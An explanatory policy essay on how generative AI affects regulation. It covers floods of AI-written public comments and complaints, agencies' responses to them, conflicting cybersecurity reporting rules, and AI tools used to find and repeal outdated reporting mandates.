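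### How weak comments drive out good ones

Broughel compares comments to the used cars in a 1970 article by the economist George Akerlof. A buyer who can't tell a sound car from one with hidden faults (a "lemon") offers a price based on average quality. Owners of the best cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers offer even less. Eventually the sound cars may disappear from the market.

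Suppose a state proposes a solvent rule, and 100 workshop owners each know something that would improve it. Collecting the evidence costs one owner $10, the next $20, and so on up to $1,000. A comment is worth $1,000 to its writer if officials fully believe it. People without evidence can't afford to write a convincing comment, so officials believe every comment they get, and all 100 owners write one.

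AI then lets 100 people who know nothing useful send comments that look just as good as those from the 100 informed owners, at almost no cost. Officials cannot tell the two groups apart, and only half the comments are informed, so they give each one half its former weight. This cuts the value of a comment to its writer from $1,000 to $500, and the 50 owners whose evidence costs more than $500 stop writing. The average comment gets worse, so officials discount them all again.

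| Round of comments | From owners | From others | Share informed | Value of a comment to its writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100% | $1,000 |
| First with AI | 100 | 100 | 50% | $500 |
| Second | 50 | 100 | 33% | $333 |
| Third | 33 | 100 | 25% | $248 |
| Fourth | 24 | 100 | 19% | $194 |

If this continues, eventually no owner writes and officials learn nothing. But whether that happens depends on how many uninformed people write. If only 25 do, about 75 owners keep writing, and each comment keeps three-quarters of its weight.

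The argument also assumes that officials can't check what a comment claims. But they can still easily distinguish an owner who attaches a laboratory measurement from someone who only sounds expert, at least until people start forging measurements. And US officials can't safely ignore all comments, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency overlooked a significant one. They may have to search through all the weak comments in case one matters, which takes up their time even if the good comments keep coming.

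The effort of commenting was already a poor filter. Broughel notes that the biggest regulated firms have long dominated the process. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research which found that individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organized interests sent enormous ones, apparently to prepare for later lawsuits. The filter therefore selected for money as well as knowledge. The furniture maker might know that a certain varnish won't dry properly in winter but say nothing because it has no lawyer, and AI could help it take part.

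### Millions of fake comments in 2017

People could flood a public process well before generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. According to the New York Attorney General's investigation, which Broughel cites, nearly 18 million were fabricated. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal. A college student who opposed repeal submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

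Simple software was enough because the senders wanted many comments rather than persuasive ones. Mass-produced comments tend to reuse the same sentences, so they are fairly easy to group and set aside. A language model can word every comment differently and add a plausible story about the sender's broadband bill, so mass-produced comments would now be harder to detect.

### Complaints about credit reports

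The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, forwards complaints about financial companies to those companies for a response. Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints had increased fivefold by September 2026. Citing the researcher Chris Schmitz, Chen attributes the increase to ordinary people finally having the tools to complain, not to fraud.

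AI looks like only one of several causes in the bureau's data. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives 352,400 complaints for 2019, 994,000 for 2021, 1.66 million for 2023, 3.19 million for 2024 and 6.64 million for 2025. Complaints quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, but they had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI therefore did not start the rise, though it may have sped it up.

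Complaints about credit reports and similar consumer reports made up 88 per cent of the total in 2025. They rose to more than 37 times their 2019 level, while all other complaints rose about fourfold. AI can write about a mortgage as easily as about a credit report, so most of the difference must have another explanation. One cause is credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad marks removed from their credit reports and use the bureau's complaint form to do it. The bureau also blames social media influencers who encourage their followers to complain. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* points to a scam that spread on TikTok in 2025. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) mentions more innocent causes, such as tight household budgets and growing awareness that the bureau exists.

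The complaints also come disproportionately from certain states. According to the bureau's figures, Georgia residents filed about 22 times as many complaints per person as Vermont residents. Georgians may have more trouble with credit, but ChatGPT alone doesn't explain the gap, since it works equally well in both states.

Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* reports that 59.3 per cent of the complaint narratives published for 2025 were identical to another, up from 3.2 per cent in 2015. That suggests people were copying templates, since a model asked to write a new complaint rarely produces identical text. AI may have written some of the templates, though, and the CFPB publishes narratives for only a minority of complaints.

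Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write about 18 per cent of the text in such complaints by late 2024. If that share applied to all 3.19 million complaints sent in 2024, AI helped with about 574,000. The total rose by 1.53 million that year, so AI could explain at most 37 per cent of the increase, even if nobody would have sent those complaints without it. AI's share may well have grown since.

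There are also fewer people complaining than complaints, because one session on the website can produce complaints about up to four companies. In 2025 about 5.1 million complaints concerned the three big credit reporting agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. If everyone complained about all three, there were about 1.7 million disputes.

### Longer letters in Britain

British public bodies have reported a similar problem, which the press calls "AI clog". TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes councils and caseworkers who face more and longer complaints with no extra budget. Some letters cite sources that don't exist or don't apply. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *The Guardian*, reports that an organization of local government lawyers said most complaints had become ten times as long, with the longest known one running to about 200 pages.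 It also reports that a caseworker for a member of parliament said about half the emails to the office involved AI in some way.

The increase in numbers is less clear. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5 per cent above the previous peak. The GMB union said the caseload at some parliamentary offices had at least doubled. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales noticed more complaints about social services that AI had probably written. None of these accounts includes a comparison that could separate the effect of AI from other reasons to complain, such as worse services.

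*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), is the widest survey so far. They used AI to search for government services under strain in 12 countries and checked the results by hand. They kept 84 of the 2,288 candidates, where AI could explain a change in demand and officials or a reputable source had blamed AI. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90 per cent of these cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. In some German social courts, the caseload rose by 55 per cent in 2025, and some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

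Schmitz and colleagues caution that their data can't show how much AI contributed. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and in some of those the figures began to rise before ChatGPT. Officials also notice an odd letter more easily than an ordinary form filled in by an AI agent, so the survey may overstate the role of long letters.

### Claims that effort used to suppress

Many of the people who now write to institutions had good reason to do so before. According to a report described in New America's *AI Risks Creating a ‘Demand Machine’ for Governments, Report Warns*, AI brings out needs previously hidden by "friction, time, or bureaucratic complexity". The same thing happened with simpler technology. Problems such as broken street lights presumably existed before Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, but Schmitz and colleagues note that reports rose by 33 per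 cent when it did.

Government budgets sometimes depend on eligible people not claiming benefits. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helped everyone with a valid claim to apply, the department would be short of money even if nobody cheated. Paying the benefits that eligible Americans now leave unclaimed could be expensive too.

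Some of the credit complaints were probably valid too. According to the CFPB, the three big agencies closed 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025 with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a report. If the additional complaints had all been worthless, that number should hardly have changed. But the agencies did not all use the same definition of relief, and a company may find it cheaper to delete an accurate bad mark than to argue about it.

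*The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of CFPB complaints from 2015 to 2024, found that complaints written with AI were more likely to win relief. This may be because AI helps people with good cases explain them, or because it makes weak cases sound stronger. In the German social courts, by contrast, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances had improved.

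If officials decide cases as carefully as before, the change in the success rate as filings increase indicates whether the additional filings have merit. Suppose an office used to uphold 400 of 1,000 complaints. If it now upholds 1,600 of 4,000, the effort of filing had been deterring the same share of valid complaints as of weak ones. If it upholds 450 of 4,000, nearly all the new complaints are weak. Few offices seem to publish the figures needed for this comparison.

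### Limits on research grants

Since 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed (NIH, *Apply Responsibly*, 2025). According to the official notice in the Federal Register (2025), some investigators had been sending large numbers of applications, some of which may have been written with AI. Some investigators submitted more than 40 in a single round.

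NIH concedes that few applications came from investigators who averaged more than six a year. The cap therefore stops extreme cases without affecting most scientists, but the number of applications can still grow a lot. A scientist who used to send two applications a year can send six, which gives reviewers three times as much to read from that scientist. NIH forbids reviewers to use AI to write their critiques. Chen cites an analysis that found applications to a dozen research funders had risen by 57 per cent since 2022.

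The ban on AI-written applications has also produced more paperwork. Investigators at the University of California, San Francisco, must now certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, according to the university's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Ticking the box takes seconds, but someone has to judge what counts as "substantially" developed.

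The NIH rule is a clearer example of AI causing a new rule than anything in bank regulation, because NIH gives AI as a reason. But it does not quite fit Chang's prediction that institutions will ask for more because people can now cope with more. NIH was protecting its reviewers' time, and would have had the same reason to act even if it had wanted no new information from scientists.

### New steps for people who complain

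The CFPB overhauled its complaint system in June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026). People who open an account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number. Anyone who complains on somebody else's behalf must disclose it. People with a mistake on their credit report must dispute it with the credit reporting agency before they complain to the CFPB. The bureau also plans to check addresses. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* describes three pages of notices and a requirement to attest that the complaint is true.

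These steps could save work overall. Suppose companies spend half an hour on each of the roughly 6 million complaints that the bureau forwards, or 3 million hours. If the new steps add five minutes to 2.2 million sessions, people who complain spend about 183,000 extra hours. Total hours would fall if the steps deterred just over 6 per cent of complaints. But a phone check is more likely to deter an elderly person with a real mistake on her credit report than a credit repair firm that files complaints as a business.

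National Mortgage News reports that the changes were influenced by the three credit reporting agencies, which are the subject of most of the complaints, and their trade groups. Companies told the bureau that they suspected fraud in about 470,000 complaints in 2025, but a single agency accounted for more than 90 per cent of those. Either fraudsters target that agency far more than the others, or it is quicker to label complaints as suspected fraud.

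The requirement to go to the agency first may change less than it seems to. In 88 per cent of credit reporting complaints, people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, although companies' own figures differ. The bureau has also decided to stop publishing complaint narratives, according to Frank on Fraud, which will make it much harder for outsiders to tell how many complaints come from AI or templates.

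### What the responses ask of people

Governments had responded explicitly in 56 per cent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. The most common response, in 21 cases, was to introduce AI tools to handle the filings, which need not create more work for the public. Governments made filing harder in 14 cases and redesigned the service in 13. The redesigns were all small, such as a service in South Korea for checking whether a court case number is genuine.

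Some British bodies have set word limits or fixed templates for complaints, and Wiltshire's council is considering AI that would summarize long emails and draft first replies. Ceredigion council in Wales rewrote its complaints policy to deal with AI (Wallace, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*, 2026). mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes two ways to ration attention without asking more of the people who file. The Information Commissioner's Office, which handles complaints about freedom of information, prioritizes cases with the greatest public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, draws lots among applications that score above a certain level.

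| Measure | Example | Effect on requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on number | NIH | Adds one | Does nothing about length |
| Limit on length | British public bodies | Adds one | May cut out facts that matter |
| Identity check | CFPB | Adds one | Real people can still send AI text |
| Disclosure or certificate | CFPB, UCSF | Adds one | Depends on honesty |
| Earlier step elsewhere | CFPB | Adds one | Delays valid complaints |
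| Fee | Australia, considered for information requests | Would add one | Puts off people with little money |
| AI that reads filings | Wiltshire, considered | None | People still have to check facts |
| Ranking by public benefit | Information Commissioner's Office | None | Private but serious cases wait |
| Lottery above a cut-off | British Academy | None | Rewards sending more entries |

Six of these nine measures add or would add a requirement, three leave requirements unchanged, and none removes one. The list is not a fair sample, because a new requirement attracts more notice than a change in how an office sorts its mail.

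A fee would do most to restore the old filter. In the solvent rule example, suppose a comment is worth at most $20 to each person with nothing to add. A $25 fee would deter all of them, and 97 of the 100 workshop owners would still comment. But $25 matters much more to someone appealing the loss of a benefit than to a company, and many countries forbid fees for welfare applications. An office could refund the fee whenever it upholds a complaint, but people would still need the money up front.

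Identity checks would have stopped much of the fraud of 2017, but they can't stop a real person from sending 200 pages. AI can help by reading long filings. It is less certain whether a US agency may rely on AI to read public comments, because the law requires the agency to consider them. A contributor to Notice & Comment doubts that an agency meets this duty when AI drafts the summary and replies and one official looks them over. Under the rules, written answers count as a sign that somebody thought about the comments, but AI has made answers, like filings, easy to produce.

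None of this would be necessary for filings that people no longer had to send. Pre-filled forms, like Denmark's tax returns, can remove some of these filings, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems partly for that reason. mySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes freedom of information requests along with the answers, so one person's request can save others from asking. An environmental office could do something similar with a question about solvents. If it published its answer to the first workshop that asked whether a new varnish counts, the other 99 would not need to write.

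## Whether AI can reconcile conflicting rules

Many American companies are in much the same position over cybersecurity as the hypothetical furniture maker whose three agencies each define a solvent differently. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) lists 117 federal regulations that set cybersecurity requirements for private firms. Of these, 48 require firms to report incidents such as break-ins and data thefts to an agency, and 15 of the 48 apply only to finance. *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations* (Healey and Dab, 2024) cites an official count of 13 forms and 10 websites for such reports. Only 3 of the 22 agencies that collected these reports accepted another agency's form.

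Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cybersecurity in the White House, now thinks AI has made harmonizing these rules less important. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) write that it has "never been less important". They expect AI to cut much of the "harmonization tax", their term for what firms spend on compliance tasks that do little for security, mostly without the most advanced agents.

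### Five kinds of bad rule

Healey and Pearl blame the tax on rules that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome, and think AI will help most with the duplicative and burdensome ones. Examples from Healey's earlier articles suggest that they are right about those two, and that conflicting, misaligned and overly detailed rules are harder for AI to help with.

Duplicative rules make a firm supply the same facts more than once. Banks told the White House that they can reuse only 30 per cent of the documents from one regulator's security examination in another's, because the scope and timing differ slightly. Language models are good at repackaging known facts. Google found that AI cut the work on first drafts of its incident reports by just over half, according to Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*.

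A rule is burdensome when the effort of complying is out of proportion to the benefit. A cloud company that wants to sell to the federal government, for example, has to submit a security plan whose blank template is more than 50 pages long. AI can fill in much of the plan if the company has good records.

An overly detailed rule can also misdirect work that AI doesn't do. Healey's example is a rule that gives pipeline operators just 15 days to fix critical software flaws. A model can track the deadlines and write up the proof of compliance, but engineers still have to install each fix and may have to stop a pump to do it. If a more dangerous flaw falls outside the rule, the engineers may fix it later than they should.

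Misaligned rules address similar subjects in different ways. Healey and Dab compare two sets of federal security measures. One has a section on suppliers that the other lacks, while the other covers blocking known malicious servers. Suppose a firm must follow one list of 40 measures and another of 50, with 30 appearing on both. AI can match the lists and spare the firm from documenting those 30 twice, but the firm still has to carry out 60 different measures.

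Conflicting rules are the hardest case, although many apparent conflicts turn out not to be conflicts. Two rules conflict only if no course of action satisfies both. Healey and Dab mention that New Jersey requires a company to tell the state police about a data breach before it tells customers, while Virginia requires it to tell the attorney general and customers at the same time. A company can obey both rules by telling the New Jersey police first and then telling everyone else at the same time. AI could be very useful for working out such a sequence across fifty states.

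If two duties contradict each other, a company can't meet both in any order. US electricity rules require companies to log everyone who enters a server room and keep the log for 90 days. If a privacy law required them to delete visitors' names within 30 days, no retention period would satisfy both rules. A model could spot the contradiction and draft a request for an exemption, but a regulator, legislature or court would have to resolve it. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1995 the Utah Supreme Court found part of a statute "entirely inoperable" because its commands could not be reconciled.

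### One incident, three agencies

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how a port terminal with a pipeline could have to report one incident under three sets of rules, from the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). All three agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security. The Coast Guard's rule has been in force since July 2025, while the other two were still proposals in the summer of 2026.

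Suppose the terminal discovers at 8 a.m. on Monday that intruders have stolen thousands of customers' personal records. At 8 p.m. it finds that they have also reached the computers that control the pumps. At noon on Wednesday it pays a ransom.

| Rule | What triggers the report | Deadline | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | Stolen personal records, Monday 8 a.m. | "Without delay" | National Response Center |
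| TSA (proposed) | Threat to the pumps, Monday 8 p.m. | Tuesday 8 p.m. | CISA |
| CISA (proposed) | Access to pump controls, Monday 8 p.m. | Thursday 8 p.m. | CISA |
| CISA (proposed) | Ransom payment, Wednesday noon | Thursday noon | CISA |

AI could draft all four reports in minutes and track the deadlines. The deadlines don't conflict, because the terminal can report to everyone as soon as it knows something. But its early reports would contain fewer facts, so it would have to send more corrections.

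The definitions cause more trouble. CISA's proposal also covers a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, and the theft on Monday morning may already have been one. If it was, the CISA deadline is 8 a.m. on Thursday instead of 8 p.m. A model can suggest an answer, but the terminal is responsible for that answer and will probably report whenever it is unsure, as banks do with suspicious payments.

Reporting may also be a small part of what these rules cost. CISA's proposal, which covers only reporting, would cost industry an estimated $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 a year for each of about 316,000 organizations. TSA's proposal also requires most of the operators it covers to run a full security programme with annual evaluations. It would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years, or about $730,000 a year for each of 293 operators. Some of that is paperwork, but an AI system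 that only wrote incident reports would save little of it.

Industry figures suggest that the compliance burden is much higher. Financial firms told the White House in 2023 that their security chiefs spend 30 to 50 per cent or more of their time on compliance. The firms want fewer requirements, so they have a reason to pick striking examples, but even half that share would be a lot of time for people whose job is to stop attacks.

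### What happens to the pressure for common rules

Firms ask for common rules because inconsistent ones cost them money. If AI removes most of that cost, they may stop asking, and agencies may never fix the inconsistencies.

Suppose firms suffer 1,000 reportable incidents a year, and each requires two reports that a common rule would make unnecessary. At $2,000 a report, the common rule would save firms $4 million a year. If agreeing on it would cost the agencies $6 million, the savings would cover that cost in a year and a half. If AI cuts the cost of a report to $200, the rule would save only $400,000 a year and take 15 years to cover its cost. In that case, an agency could reasonably decide to keep the existing rules.

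The calculation leaves out what the government loses. The Congressional Research Service points out that when reports go to different agencies under different definitions, no agency sees the whole threat. A common rule might let CISA recognize a series of attacks a day earlier and warn the next victim. Cheaper compliance wouldn't reduce that benefit, but it would give firms less reason to lobby for a common rule. Small firms without good AI tools would also lose their strongest allies, because the large companies that lead the lobbying would probably automate first.

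Chaudhri and colleagues likewise warn that applying computational tools blindly "may entrench inefficiencies rather than reduce them". They want governments to ask whether a rule needs reform before automating compliance with it.

Healey and Pearl argue that industry and policymakers should keep pushing for smarter rules. AI is improving both attack and defence, so they think it is even more important that regulation doesn't waste security teams' time. Healey had written in January that automated reporting does not mean governments should "cease their efforts at harmonization". This advice is sensible, but it leaves open who will keep pushing once the largest firms have solved their own compliance problem.

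Pressure to harmonize the rules has achieved very little so far. A federal council made eight recommendations for streamlining incident reports in 2023, and by May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had not reported what became of them. A forum of regulators has been inactive since late 2024. One industry participant told GAO that a solution was no closer than it had been ten years earlier. In *Why Cyber Regulatory Harmonization Won't Work*, the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, complains about an eight-year wait for a harmonization plan. If years of complaints produced so little while firms bore the full cost of compliance, firms probably give up only a small chance of reform by automating.

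Some differences between rules are also worth keeping. When criminals disrupted the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the government had to know at once in case fuel ran short. Healey and Dab point out that information about which security measures work can wait for weeks. The Coast Guard declined to adopt CISA's definition of an incident because it uses the reports for a different purpose. Cheap translation lets each agency keep a definition that suits its work, at less cost to firms.

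Other differences lack that justification. Healey and Dab trace five of their eight causes of inconsistency to agencies' internal habits and powers. For example, the SEC gives companies four days to disclose a serious cyber incident because it already used that deadline for other important news. In theory, an agency could fix many such differences on its own. Nick Leiserson, a former White House official, called the whole matter "a coordination problem inside the government".

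### Filing once at the border

Customs offices have tackled a similar problem by changing how agencies deal with one another. A shipment of food may need approval from customs, the health ministry and the agriculture ministry. Under a system called a single window, the trader submits the information once, and the system passes each agency the part it needs.

Singapore opened the first national system, TradeNet, in 1989. According to widely cited official figures, a trader previously submitted between 3 and 35 documents and waited two to seven days for a permit. With TradeNet, the trader submitted one electronic form and usually received the permit within minutes. Singapore also simplified its procedures at the time, so the software wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

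Faster paperwork matters because delays reduce trade. Simeon Djankov, Caroline Freund and Cong Pham estimated in 2010 that each extra day before a product ships cuts trade by more than 1 per cent. A single window that saved three days would therefore raise trade by roughly 3 per cent, provided the permit was what held up the goods.

Costa Rica moved exports to an electronic single window in stages. Jerónimo Carballo and colleagues compared exports already using it with exports that were not, and found that the single window increased exports. This comparison is more convincing than Singapore's before-and-after figures, although Costa Rica's government may have started with the products that were easiest to move.

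Such systems take a long time to build. In 2006 Congress required US agencies that license or clear imports and exports to join a common system. Eight years later, President Obama ordered them to finish it by the end of 2016, but the customs agency completed the core only in 2018. Writing the software was probably easier than getting dozens of agencies to agree on what each piece of data meant and who could see it. AI can now write much of the software, but officials still have to reach those agreements.

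### Laws against asking twice

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on trade procedures, in force since 2017, agencies in a single window should not ask traders for information they have already submitted to it, except in urgent or other limited cases. Some countries apply the same principle much more widely. Since 2014, Belgian law has required federal agencies to reuse data that the government already holds. Spanish law gives people the right not to supply documents that a public authority already has. A 2018 European regulation extends the principle across borders for listed procedures, such as registering a business, though users generally have to request the transfer.

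The evidence on savings is weaker than it is for customs. The European Commission once forecast that asking for information only once would save about €5 billion a year across the EU, but it made this forecast to support a policy and did not base it on measured savings. Estonia estimates that X-Road, the system its agencies use to exchange data, saves hundreds of years of working time annually, based on an assumed saving per query. Denmark's pre-filled tax returns are probably better evidence that the approach reduces work.

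A ban on duplicate requests achieves little on its own, as the United States shows. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must certify that a new form does not unnecessarily duplicate information it can reasonably get elsewhere. Agencies have still built up 48 sets of incident reporting requirements. An agency that defines an incident slightly differently can say it is asking for different information.

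The furniture maker's agencies could say the same about their three definitions of a solvent. Agencies could get around this by collecting raw facts instead of conclusions. The workshop would report once which products it bought and how much of each, and every agency would apply its own definition to the list. The port terminal could submit one timeline of the attack, and each agency's software would check whether the incident met that agency's threshold. Healey and Dab suggest a clearinghouse that forwards each incident report to whichever agencies need it. AI would make this easier, since it can pull the relevant facts out of a messy account, and the agencies would pay for the translation instead of the firms.

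A central store of incident reports would, however, tempt attackers. Industry groups worry that an intruder could use it to find weaknesses at many companies. CISA has also been short of resources in 2025 and 2026, and a single overloaded office could serve firms worse than several separate ones.

Agencies can also leave their rules as they are and accept compliance with another authority's rules instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes laws in California, Illinois and New York that let a developer satisfy state requirements by following a qualifying federal framework. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules also breaks state law. The states wrote these provisions before a comprehensive federal law existed, which shows that legislators can plan for overlap before firms have to pay for it.

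CISA proposed something similar for incidents. A firm could skip the CISA report if it had already sent a "substantially similar" one to another agency, and if that agency had agreed to share it with CISA. Critics in Congress and industry objected that the standard was so strict that few existing reports would qualify. A generous version of the exception would help the port terminal more than faster drafting, because staff would have fewer reports to check during an attack.

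### Rules that software can read

Chaudhri and colleagues, who include computer scientists and an economist, propose giving regulations a structured form that software can read. *Computing can help fix red tape—but it shouldn’t write the rules*, a post about a related article, describes publishing this structured version alongside the legal text. The structured version would list who has to do what, by when and with what exceptions. If the two conflicted, the legal text would prevail.

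For the solvent rules, each agency's entry might name the firms covered, the reporting date and the chemicals that count. Software could then show at once that the fire department counts acetone and the environmental office doesn't. At present someone has to read both rules closely to find the difference, and may miss it until an inspector finds it.

Governments can publish precise rules as code that gives an answer. The company Symbium has done this with parts of California's permit rules for home solar panels. Researchers in London turned parts of the British Nationality Act into a logic program as early as the 1980s, but writing such programs by hand took so much expert time that few governments tried.

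Language models reduce that work. In 2023 Samyar Janatian and colleagues had GPT-4 turn legislation into step-by-step decision paths. In a blind comparison with paths written by people, 60 per cent of GPT-4's were rated as good or better. The other 40 per cent were rated worse, so the model's paths would need checking before publication. GPT-4 is now several generations old, though, and Chaudhri and colleagues say that reliability has improved significantly since.

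An agency that publishes its own structured version of a rule saves thousands of firms from each paying for a translation and from the risk that their software misreads the rule. But the format doesn't make two agencies agree, and software that can handle any number of definitions could make it easier to leave them different. Whether agencies align their definitions depends largely on whether anyone has to act on the inconsistencies the software reveals. A legislature could, for instance, require an agency to explain in writing why its definition of an incident differs from CISA's.

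Writing rules in symbols can't settle what vague language means either. The Pentagon once told defence contractors to correct software flaws "in a timely manner". To encode that phrase, an agency would have to choose a number of days. Contractors would then know their deadline, but the agency might choose badly, since a week is too long for some flaws and too short for others.

### A protocol for reactor reviews

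Dave and colleagues propose a protocol for nuclear licensing that connects a firm directly to its regulator. NuScale, a reactor developer, spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work to get one design certified, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent about 4,000 formal requests for information during the review. Dave and colleagues argue that most of the trouble in such reviews comes from keeping a shared technical record consistent when each organization also has information the other may not see.

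In their design, the developer and the regulator each keep a private store of documents, and both add to a shared public record that nobody can alter afterwards. An exchange works roughly like this:

- Each AI agent presents a digital card stating whom it represents and what it may do.
- The regulator's agent sends a question in a fixed format, so that software can tell what kind of reply it needs.
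- The developer's agent searches its own documents and drafts an answer.
- People approve the steps that matter for safety, and the signed answer goes into the shared record with a code that reveals any later change.

The pilot demonstrates this cycle of question and answer, but the projected savings are not based on a reactor licensed this way. If the projections are right, the protocol could bring reviews of new reactors within the 18-month limit set by an executive order of May 2025. Reviews using separate AI agents would exceed that limit by three months, while reviews using agents with the protocol would finish three months early.

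Dave and colleagues also suggest that similar protocols could save the United States $210 billion to $330 billion a year. They get this estimate by applying the projected nuclear saving of 50 to 77 per cent to the value of all federal paperwork. The estimate is hard to believe, because tax forms account for most of the hours spent on that paperwork and rarely lead to months of questions and answers.

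The protocol also leaves disputes about meaning to people. NuScale and the Commission spent part of the review arguing over whether certain accidents were "credible events" that the design had to withstand, because nobody had defined the term precisely. With the protocol, their agents could have found the disagreement sooner and recorded both positions clearly, but the Commission would still have had to decide which accidents counted.

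## Whether AI can help remove rules

Reconciling rules or publishing them as code leaves them in force. The number of rules falls only if governments repeal old ones faster than they add new ones. Suppose an agency adds 60 rules a year and repeals 2 per cent of its rule stock. The stock stops growing when the two are equal:

rule stock = rules added per year ÷ share repealed per year

If an agency writes 60 rules a year and repeals 2% of its stock each year, the stock eventually settles at 60 ÷ 0.02, or 3,000 rules. If AI doubles the number of rules the agency writes and changes nothing else, the stock settles at 6,000. If AI also doubles the share the agency repeals, the stock stays at 3,000, but firms have to learn 120 new rules a year instead of 60.

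### Why rules pile up

Officials have more to fear from repealing a rule than from keeping it because, as Chaudhri and colleagues point out, agencies suffer more for allowing something that later causes harm than for forbidding something useful. If the fire department drops a varnish rule and a workshop burns down, reporters will ask who dropped it. They are unlikely to write about the hours workshops spent complying with an unnecessary rule.

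Many rules also have defenders. Civil liberties groups want reports on police cameras, and a firm that has already bought a filter may want its rivals to be required to buy one too.

Repealing a rule also takes staff time, because someone has to find it, check what depends on it, consult the people it affects and draft the change. Virginia law requires agencies to review each regulation every four years. According to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026), agencies used to skip the review or simply declare that the rule was still necessary.

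AI can do much of the searching and drafting, but it does little about blame or the rules' defenders. It could even weaken the demand for repeal, just as it could weaken the demand for common rules. Suppose a solvent report costs a state's workshops $80,000 a year, and repealing it would take $50,000 of officials' time. The repeal pays for itself in under eight months. If AI cuts the cost of the report by 72 per cent and the cost of the repeal by half, that takes 13 months. AI strengthens the case for a repeal only if it cuts the cost of repealing by a larger percentage than the cost of complying.

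### San Francisco's unread reports

San Francisco's municipal code and council resolutions run to about 16 million words, and many passages require city departments to write reports. Nobody had a full list of these requirements, so a team at Stanford University built a tool called STARA to make one.

The team first defined a mandated report, as Apolitical describes. STARA splits the law into provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references relevant to each. A language model then checks each provision against the definition. The search found 528 mandated reports, according to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). The number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce grew by about 10 per cent.

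The city attorney's office then asked departments which reports they still needed. In June 2025 it proposed deleting or merging 174 reports, 36 per cent of those the city could amend, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*. One was a report every two years on newspaper racks, all of which the city had removed by 2025. The city attorney, David Chiu, said his office would probably never have tried this without the tool, because the code is so long.

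Surani and colleagues don't give an error rate for the search. In a separate search for city commissions, STARA found all 111 that officials knew about and 33 more, which suggests it misses little.

Arranging the vote took much longer than the search. On 30 June 2026 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, postponed a decision on the 362-page ordinance because several members could not tell what it changed. According to Mission Local (2026), the board's clerk pointed out that the official summary left out some of the changes. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude to understand the text.

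The board passed the ordinance two weeks later by 7 votes to 4. By then the sponsor had restored several duties, including reports on sexual harassment and a requirement that police and prosecutors share data on domestic violence. The final text still cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, according to Mission Local.

The ordinance saves officials time but barely reduces paperwork for firms and residents, because the reporting duties fall on the city's own departments. It also gives residents less information for checking on those departments.

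Congress has a larger backlog of the same kind. STARA found more than 11,000 reporting duties in federal statutes, including thousands missing from the official list. Congress would still have to vote to repeal these duties.

### How Virginia counted its cuts

In 2022 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, told agencies to remove a quarter of their regulatory requirements. The state counted 335,511 requirements in total, mostly by looking for words such as "shall" and "must". When Youngkin left office in January 2026, his Office of Regulatory Management reported a cut of 35.7 per cent, or 119,784 requirements.

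Agencies had already cut 26.8 per cent when Youngkin ordered an AI review in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin*. At most a quarter of the total reduction therefore came after the order, and agencies might have made some of those cuts without AI.

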